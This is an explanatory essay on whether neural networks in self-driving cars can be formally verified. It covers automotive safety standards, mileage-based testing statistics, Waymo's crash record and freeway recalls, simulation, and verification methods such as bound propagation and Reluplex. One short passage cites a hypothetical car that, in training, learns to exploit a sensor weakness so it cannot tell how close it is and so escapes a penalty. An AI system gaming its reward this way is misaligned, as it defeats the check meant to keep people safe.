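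Somebody must also decide who counts as a person, and whether that includes someone walking a bicycle, as the woman in the Uber crash was. Testers score the detector against human-drawn labels, so if the labellers skip a man in a wheelchair, the detector can miss him without the miss counting toward the 1%.

Even with perfect labels, a detector can meet a target for its average miss rate while missing one group of pedestrians far more often than others. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses half of wheelchair users but only 0.5% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is just under 1%, so it still meets the 1% target.

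The target also doesn't limit runs of misses, which are likely because successive images of the same person look so alike. Suppose the network misses a person in 1% of images on average, but after one miss has a 90% chance of missing the same person in the next image. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about one person in 260. Failures can also coincide across sensors. A camera and a lidar that each miss 1% of people will both miss the same person one time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent, and fog interferes with both.

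Engineers could improve the target by adding requirements about wheelchairs, labels and consecutive misses. But these requirements would still specify frequencies, and a reviewer under ISO 26262 would want to check what the network must output for a given image.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a memory error that changes a weight. But a detector can miss a woman in a dark coat without any malfunction, when the processor has done the arithmetic correctly and the weights are the ones the developers approved. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design isn't good enough for the situation.

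ISO 21448, published in 2022 and usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers design insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or spray from a lorry, that could turn a weakness in the design into a hazard. They address known dangerous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the operational design domain, for example by keeping the car off the road in heavy spray. They also search for unknown dangerous scenarios through simulation and driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The list of scenarios is never complete, so the argument always involves some estimate of what is missing.

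This describes the missed pedestrian much better than ISO 26262 does. But Salay and Czarnecki examined a draft of SOTIF in 2018 and found that it applied to the hazard analysis and to tests of the whole vehicle, and did not tell developers how to build a software component. ISO 26262 did have detailed rules for this, but they did not suit neural networks.

The line between a fault and an insufficiency is not always clear. Salay and colleagues count defects in the training set among the faults peculiar to machine learning. If a network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat because the developers forgot to include dark coats in the training set, the miss results from a fault in their work. If they collected the best data anyone could and the network still misses her, the miss looks more like an insufficiency. The engineers would follow different procedures in the two cases, although the danger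 to the pedestrian is the same.

Strange behavior can also come from a fault rather than an insufficiency. Salay and colleagues imagine a car that loses points in training for driving too close to others, and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it can't tell how close it is. They trace this to a faulty scoring rule, so ISO 26262 already covers it. A driver who stops paying attention because the automation usually works well is a harder case, since the car has not malfunctioned and the driver may not have misused it in any obvious way. For this reason, they recommended a broader definition of hazard in 2017.

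### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

In December 2024, ISO addressed machine learning in cars directly with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full standard. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover insufficiencies. It also sets out a life cycle for data, from dataset requirements to maintenance, and covers monitoring in service, retraining and renewed approval.

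ISO/PAS 8800 does not restore the chain from hazard to code. ISO explains in the introduction that the technology varies too much and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so developers have to build an assurance argument for their own project. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and reports that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. For example, a team can test the detector against the 1% figure without being able to derive that figure from a safety goal.

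UL 4600, from the US organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), starts at the other end, with the complete vehicle. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and it gives long lists of things the argument should consider. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that these include weaknesses specific to networks, such as inputs that somebody has altered to fool them. An independent assessor checks the case but may work for the same company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor. (How companies build such cases in practice is a separate matter.)

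None of these documents appears to require formal verification of a neural network. ISO 26262 comes closest. In its 2011 edition, the table of methods for verifying a software unit recommends formal verification at levels C and D, but does not highly recommend it. The table was written for code, and Salay and Czarnecki add that for a trained model, formal verification can only show that the model meets whatever partial specification someone has managed to write. IEC 61508, the older industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, highly recommends formal methods for the most critical systems. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI for those systems.

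The verification chapter of ISO/PAS 8800 has headings for component testing, integration, and virtual and physical testing, but none for formal proof. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images) among the measures the specification recommends. The specification might still include formal verification as an option, but it sets no detailed requirements, so it is unlikely to make formal verification mandatory. UL 4600 requires no specific technology or design approach, so developers can choose whether to include a proof in the safety case.

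ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a general standard for AI and is not specific to cars. It is a 23-page guide to using formal methods to check that a network is robust, meaning that its performance holds up when conditions vary. According to the guide, statistics can demonstrate robustness, but proving it takes formal analysis. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 suggests the overview in the same series as further reading but doesn't mention the part on formal methods.

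Ullrich and colleagues think that formal proofs of safety "cannot be expected at this stage" for complex AI systems, partly because the systems' behavior depends on data. They favour evidence from data throughout a system's life. Their argument is a persuasive reason not to expect a proof that a whole learned driving system is safe. It is a weaker reason to rule out proving one property of one finished network, because the weights stay fixed after training and the proof need not mention the training data, although each new version would need a new proof.

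The standards are still changing. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it, and has abandoned two preliminary projects for revising it. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition of ISO 26262 would adapt the software requirements to machine learning and come out in 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) estimates that it will come out in the second quarter of 2028. Carmakers are also finding new uses for AI, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

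### Partial specifications

Engineers who cannot specify a network completely can often say something that must hold for every input, and critics of the second premise can fairly object that this is enough to work with. Salay and Czarnecki write such a partial specification as a pair of conditions:

for every input I, if I satisfies pre, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post

F is the function the network computes. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input, while a partial one may allow many.

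Physical limits are the simplest case. Salay and colleagues suggest that a detector should never report a pedestrian 9 feet tall or more, a limit that Salay and Czarnecki later lowered to 8 feet. Such a limit directly constrains the network's output and removes some false alarms. It does not prevent the network from missing people, since a detector that never reports anybody would satisfy it. A programmer can also enforce the limit with one line of code after the network, without proving anything about the network.

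To reduce misses, engineers need a condition that guarantees a person is present. Salay and Czarnecki try "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head", suitably connected and standing up. This excludes a person in a wheelchair, which is acceptable because the rule is meant to cover only some pedestrians. But a computer can't check the rule against an image without first finding the legs, and "leg" is no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

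Another approach compares the network's outputs, which avoids the need for definitions. If the network finds a pedestrian in an image, it should still find her when the whole image moves one pixel to the right. In symbols, F(g(I)) = F(I), where F is the network, I is the image and g is the shift. This requirement is precise, and it catches a miss when the network finds the pedestrian in only one of the two images. But a network that misses her in both still passes. The requirement is also harder to state for the changes that matter most on the road, because no exact formula turns an image of a dry street into one of a snowy street.

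Traffic rules and following distances constrain the car as a whole. Engineers can write a simple rule for red lights in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□ (red ∧ before → ○ before)

In temporal logic, the red-light rule requires that at every moment (□), if the light is red and the car is before the stop line, the car is still before the line at the next moment (○). Formalizing real traffic law also requires exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car through, and someone has to replace words such as "reasonable" with numbers. Even the simple rule depends on "red" meaning the light's actual color. If a network mistakes red for green, the planner can satisfy the rule according to its inputs while the car drives into the junction.

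A required following distance comes from mechanics. Let the car behind travel at v₁ and the car in front at v₂. If the car in front brakes at b₂, and the car behind reacts after a time t and then brakes less hard, at b₁, the gap between them must be at least

d = v₁t + v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², the gap has to be at least about 34 metres to avoid a collision. This requirement concerns the positions of two cars. It can also be applied to a neural controller that receives the gap and the two speeds as numbers, because an engineer can then require full braking whenever the gap is less than the safe distance for those speeds. One can then try to prove that the network brakes fully in every such case, across all values of its three inputs.

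If the perception system estimates a gap of 40 metres when the true gap is 30, the controller can satisfy its specification while the car is too close. Engineers have to add a perception contract, which is a stated limit on the estimate's error, and then find evidence that the camera network stays within that limit.

Partial specifications therefore weaken the second premise most for controllers with a few measured inputs, and leave it largely intact for perception. This complicates the argument for proof, because without a specification, engineers cannot review a perception network in the ordinary way, but they also have little to prove about it.

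A different objection applies to the controllers. Salay and Czarnecki propose that if developers can specify a safety requirement completely, they should implement it with ordinary code rather than machine learning. The following-distance rule would take only a few lines of code, which could override a network that drives too close. A developer might still train a controller for comfort or good progress through traffic, and want a proof that it keeps its distance without constant overrides. But the safety requirement alone makes neither a neural controller nor a proof about one necessary.

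## How much safety can be shown by driving and simulation

The third premise is that testing cannot provide enough evidence before the cars go on the road. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the US research institute RAND, makes the best-known case for this. It calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The programme, now called Waymo, has since driven about 200 times as far with nobody at the wheel, so it is possible to check how much of the argument still holds.

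### The mileage argument

Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. If every mile carries the same chance, a fleet drives n miles without a death with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester wants a distance so long that a fleet with death rate p would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

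Even a fleet that is better than human drivers would probably fail this test. If the cars are 20% safer, they will average 2.4 deaths over 275 million miles, and their chance of having none is about 9%. The tester therefore has to allow for some deaths and compare the numbers. Suppose human drivers would have D deaths over the test distance, and the cars average 0.8D. Chance makes the cars' count vary by about √(0.8D) either way, so the difference of 0.2D is statistically significant at the 5% level only if

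0.2D > 1.645 × √(0.8D)

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that chance exceeds 5% of the time. D then has to be at least 54, which takes human drivers about 5 billion miles. Even at that distance, bad luck would make the test fail half the time. For an 80% chance of success, Kalra and Paddock calculate 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of a hundred.

The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. If they are only 5% safer, the test takes 215 billion miles. If they cause 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, because human drivers would cause about six deaths over that distance and the cars only one or two.

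Safer roads require longer tests because there are fewer fatal accidents to compare. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) repeats an estimate, attributed to the German engineer Hermann Winner and co-authors, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Showing a reduction there at 5% significance would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres (4.1 billion miles), ten times the average distance between fatal accidents. That factor of ten is roughly right if the cars are twice as safe as human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would average ten fatal accidents and the cars five, and human drivers would have five or fewer by chance only about 7% of the time.

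Some published figures are larger still because they are based on a stricter safety target. Concas and colleagues cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman and his co-authors, in which a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, has one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days. This is one failure per billion hours, so a test would take several billion hours. At 25 mph, the US death rate of 2013 is one death per 3.7 million hours. If a catastrophic failure means one death, the example requires cars about 270 times safer than human drivers.

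Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock's results for them are much less discouraging:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
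| Rate 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the software does not change. If a developer changes the software after 200 million miles, the change may fix one fault and introduce another, and the formula gives no way to count the earlier miles toward the new version. Those miles still provide some evidence about the new version's safety, because the two versions usually have a lot in common, but engineers have to judge how much weight to give them.

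The test roads also have to represent the roads where people will use the cars. Miles driven in Phoenix are poor evidence of how a car will drive in Boston snow, and even within a city, a developer can collect easy miles quickly by avoiding difficult junctions.

The assumption of independence fails most clearly for a fleet. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Their mistakes were not independent because the cars shared a driving system. When failures are grouped, a record without any is weaker evidence of safety. If deaths came in groups of three, there would be a third as many separate events to observe, and the failure-free distance required would rise from 275 million miles to about 825 million.

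The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars got better. A fleet that took twelve years to match the old rate might be worse than human drivers by then.

The formula also uses only miles and deaths. It leaves out what an engineer already knows from studying the software and testing it on a track, as well as near misses and injuries, which are also evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, mathematical analysis and pilot studies to test driving, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these methods.

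### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. That is about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 182 runs from about 157 to 210, so the reduction is between 79% and 85%, not counting any error in the human benchmark. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures imply about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes the estimate is less precise, but even the upper limit of its interval, about 9, would be an 85% reduction.

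The method comes from earlier papers by Waymo's researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, used data from 56.7 million miles. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

The human benchmark is a more likely source of error than chance. Waymo calculates it from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate because the federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, instead of 82%. Crash rates are higher late at night,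 but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and they think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. The types of crash don't fit that explanation very well. Waymo's largest reduction was at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404, and automatic braking has so far done little for ordinary cars there. An insurance study that Waymo cites also found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for models from 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features. The critics' objection about distracted drivers is stronger. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive,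 so nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers in the same way.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently analyzed about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The IIHS also reviewed 736 crash reports and judged that people would normally have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. Counting only crashes of that kind, Waymo's cars had 1.28 per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS relied on Waymo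 for the mileage. Other companies don't have to disclose theirs, so the IIHS could not calculate their driverless crash rates.

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's easiest test. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that this was the only death in the federal crash data on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. Even if it were the only death in the fleet's entire record, the upper 95% limit on the fleet's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is higher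 than the human rate. The low rate of serious injuries makes such a high death rate unlikely, but the death count alone can't rule it out. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The figure of 1.09 is also only a rough benchmark for a fleet. When two human-driven cars collide and someone dies, the national rate counts one death over the mileage of both cars. A fleet's record counts every fatal crash that one of its cars is in, including the one in which the motorcyclist died. A fair benchmark would count a crash once for each human-driven car involved, which would make the human rate higher. For crashes in general, Waymo notes that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

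Waymo's record also pools data from every version of its software. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the company would probably notice after about 15 million miles, which its fleet can drive in two months or less. A 20% rise would take around 250 million miles to detect, nearly as many as the entire record, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version long before then. Nobody could detect a change in the death rate from one version to the next.

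### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles. Its cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones on freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the first cases. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, the seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software, and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

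The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two events prompted the state to act, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". The department said that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped freeway rides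 nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November it was still keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so they would not have changed its injury figures even if the figures had included freeways. Even injuries might not have changed the figures much. If each of the 24 incidents from April to November had injured someone and Waymo had counted them, the 82% reduction would have become 80%. But if each had seriously injured a road worker, the 95% reduction in serious crashes would have become about 53%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a fault that appears only in one kind of place. Judging how bad the fault is also requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly, which Waymo's filing to NHTSA does not give.

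Other recalls followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went out. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but might not stop. A repair for such a fault is hard to check by ordinary driving, because only the miles with a school bus or a flood test the repair.

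According to Infobae, Koopman argues that company dashboards of combined safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual failures. The closed lanes support his argument. But raw crash counts can exaggerate the danger. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because there were more cars, while the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

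### Scenarios in simulation

Simulators let engineers skip the uneventful miles. In scenario-based testing, they describe a situation with a few adjustable numbers, such as another car's speed and how close it cuts in, and run the driving software through many versions of it. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

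The perfect score is weaker evidence than the 82%, because software that keeps to the speed limit avoids starting many of the crashes that people cause by speeding or driving drunk. In the 82% result, the other driver still makes the mistake and the software has to respond to it. But both results come from crashes that human drivers had. Those are unlikely to include someone steering between cones into a closed lane to avoid another hazard, so software could do well on all of them and still make mistakes that people rarely make.

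Difficult scenarios don't give a crash rate by themselves, because the simulator contains far more danger than a real road. Engineers can correct for this with importance sampling. Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously close, and that the software crashes in one out of every 50 close cut-ins. Its crash rate is then two per million cut-ins, and a simulator that copied real traffic would need 50 million cut-ins to produce 100 crashes. An engineer can instead make half of the simulated cut-ins close. Now 10,000 runs include 5,000 close cut-ins and about 100 crashes. Close cut-ins are 5,000 times more common in the simulator than on the road, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

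(100 / 5,000) / 10,000 = 2 per million

The engineer gets the same estimate with one five-thousandth of the runs. But the estimate relies on the figure of one close cut-in in 10,000, which has to come from observing real traffic. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the crash rate is ten times higher than the engineer thinks. The estimate also leaves out any danger missing from the scenarios, however common it is on the road.

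Engineers can also search for failures directly. A program runs a scenario, records how close the car came to hitting something, and changes the speeds or timing slightly. It keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision and repeats this until the car crashes or time runs out. This usually finds a crash in far fewer runs than random testing would. The engineer learns one way the car can crash, but not how often that will happen on the road. If the search finds no crash, the car may be safe in that scenario, or the program may have missed the conditions that cause one.

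Simulation cannot cover every combination of driving conditions. Ghalan and colleagues calculate that testing every combination of ten strengths of a disturbance, such as fog, at 133 points on one simulated road would take 10¹³³ tests, and they propose mathematical proof as a complement. Testing is still useful without full coverage, because a good random sample is enough to estimate a failure rate. Such a sample is much less useful for ruling out a failure that occurs only in one narrow range of conditions.

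### Whether the simulator matches the road

A simulated test is useful only if the car would behave the same way on a real road. Ghalan and colleagues tried to replace the fog in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a standard physical formula. The formula reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road portion of the picture. Yet their steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Images can therefore be similar by an ordinary measure and still make a network steer differently, so realistic pictures are not enough to validate a simulator for testing a learned component. Because both fogs were artificial, the experiment did not measure how well CARLA matches a real road.

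A better check is to compare the network's commands on matching real and simulated drives, but good matches are hard to get. Ghalan and colleagues considered a set of real photographs that pairs views of the same places in bad weather and in clear conditions. The photographs in each pair came from separate drives, so the camera position and surroundings differed as well as the weather. An engineer comparing a real drive with a simulated one has the same problem, since a parked van that the simulator left out might cause a different command.

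Simulations can also be wrong about how other people would behave. In a reconstructed crash, the recorded movements of the other driver are reliable only until the software does something that the original driver didn't. If the software brakes a second earlier, the other driver might brake too, or swerve, and the simulator has to predict which. Engineers can check such predictions against plentiful data from ordinary traffic, but they have much less data on the last second before a serious crash, when the predictions matter most.

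### Before and after release

Test driving and simulation can't establish a self-driving car's death rate before release. No developer can drive the hundreds of millions of miles required with test drivers, and simulation can't replace that driving unless someone has shown that it predicts deaths on real roads, which would also take a lot of real driving. Injury rates are easier to test. A developer could drive the 3.9 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's table, although when a test driver takes over before an accident, engineers have to work out what the car would have done. Known hazards, such as a closed lane or a stopped school bus, are easier still because engineers can set them up on a track as often as they like.

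Much of the premise no longer holds for Waymo on city streets after release, because its injury rate there is well established and far below the human one. If its cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a few more years of driving should be enough to show it. Kalra and Paddock suggested pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use, and Waymo's expansion from city to city has served as a very large one. However, the public bears the risk while this evidence is being collected, and the evidence doesn't transfer to another company's cars or to roads that Waymo hasn't driven much.

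Driving and simulation are both poor at ruling out failures in conditions that nobody thought to test, which is the strongest reason to want a proof. But a proof needs definitions that the software can check, and a closed lane, like a pedestrian, is hard to define that way, especially when the only marking is a row of cones with gaps wide enough to drive through.

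## Proving limits on what a network can output

The fourth premise is that mathematical proof can cover conditions that nobody has tested. This is easiest to check for a network by itself, leaving out the car's motion. An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

where f is the function the network computes. X might contain every image of one bend in fog of any density, and Y every steering angle within a degree of the right one.

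Most verification programs look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the program finds one, the property is false, and the engineer has an input to study. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. A method is sound if it never claims to have proved something false, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. One that tried a million random inputs and reported a proof if none failed would always give an answer, but it wouldn't be sound because it could miss a counterexample.

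### A steering network with two units

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

s = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose a network with two units steers a car back to the middle of its lane. Let x be how far the car has drifted, from 0 to 1 metre, and s the steering command. The engineer wants to prove that s never exceeds 0.6. The first unit outputs x. The second outputs 0 up to x = 0.5 and x − 0.5 beyond that. The network subtracts the second output from the first, so s equals x up to x = 0.5 and stays at 0.5 beyond that. The command always lies between 0 and 0.5, so the limit holds. A network with thousands of units is too large to check by hand this way, so verification programs compute bounds on its output.

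The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. The first unit ranges from 0 to 1. Since x − 0.5 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, the second unit ranges from 0 to 0.5. The bounds on their difference are therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that s stays below 0.6. The difference could reach 1 only if the first unit received x = 1 while the second received 0.5 or less, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units receiving the same x.

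Linear bounds keep that information, because they express the limits on each unit as formulas in x. The first unit equals x, since x is never negative. The second is never less than x − 0.5, and on this range it is never more than x/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Subtracting these limits from x gives

x − x/2 ≤ s ≤ x − (x − 0.5)

so s is at least x/2 and at most 0.5. As x is never below 0, the bounds are 0 and 0.5. This is the true range, and it proves the limit.

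Whether the proof works depends on the choice of lower line. Zero is also a correct lower limit for the second unit, but it only shows that s ≤ x, which allows values up to 1 again. Any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the unit's output and gives an upper bound of 1 − α/2 on the steering, so the proof works only if α is at least 0.8.

The engineer can also split the input range and bound each piece separately. If the range from 0 to 1 is cut into ten equal pieces, even interval arithmetic succeeds. For x between 0.9 and 1, the first unit is at most 1 and the second at least 0.4, so s is at most 0.6. None of the other pieces gives a higher bound. This method takes ten calculations instead of one, and the number grows quickly as inputs are added. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces takes 100,000 calculations.

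### Exact search and the aircraft networks

A program can also split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. In each case, the network is a linear formula. In the steering example, only the second unit is undecided. If it is on, s = 0.5, and if it is off, s = x with x at most 0.5. Checking both cases gives an exact answer. But a network with n undecided units can have 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

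*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to skip most of the cases. The program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the possible range of every variable. A unit whose input can no longer change sign needs no split, and the team often found that they had to split only about a tenth of the units.

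"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and were exploring whether 45 small networks, under 3 megabytes in total, could replace it. Each network takes in the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

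Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found a fault in one network, which should have either advised "clear of conflict" or repeated its previous advice of a weak left turn, but did neither for some inputs. The team planned to retrain it.

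A counterexample can also mean that the specification is wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The program found violations in 35 networks, but the team judged the behavior acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their last advice. Katz and colleagues didn't prove that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision, since that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards.

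### Why exact answers can take so long

Katz and colleagues showed that proving limits on a ReLU network's output is NP-complete, so no program is likely to be fast on every such network. One can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running it through the network, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

The argument starts from one of those problems, called 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". A single ReLU can represent a condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

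y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if at least one of the three parts holds and 0 if none does. A network can compute this for all n conditions and add up the results. The total can reach n only if some choice satisfies the entire list, so a program that quickly settled every question about ReLU networks would quickly solve every 3-SAT problem as well.

The network's inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, including 0.5, which is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but as written they don't, because at 0.5 they output 0, which the stated condition accepts. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) would work, since between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the original proof, and showed that the problem remains hard for networks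 with a single hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how long a proof will take for a particular network. But it means nobody can guarantee in advance that a proof will finish in time.

### Bounds for larger networks

For larger networks, most programs rely on bound propagation, which extends the linear bounds in the steering example to many layers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive the unit always passes z on, and if u is negative it always outputs 0. Otherwise, the program encloses it between two lines:

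αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

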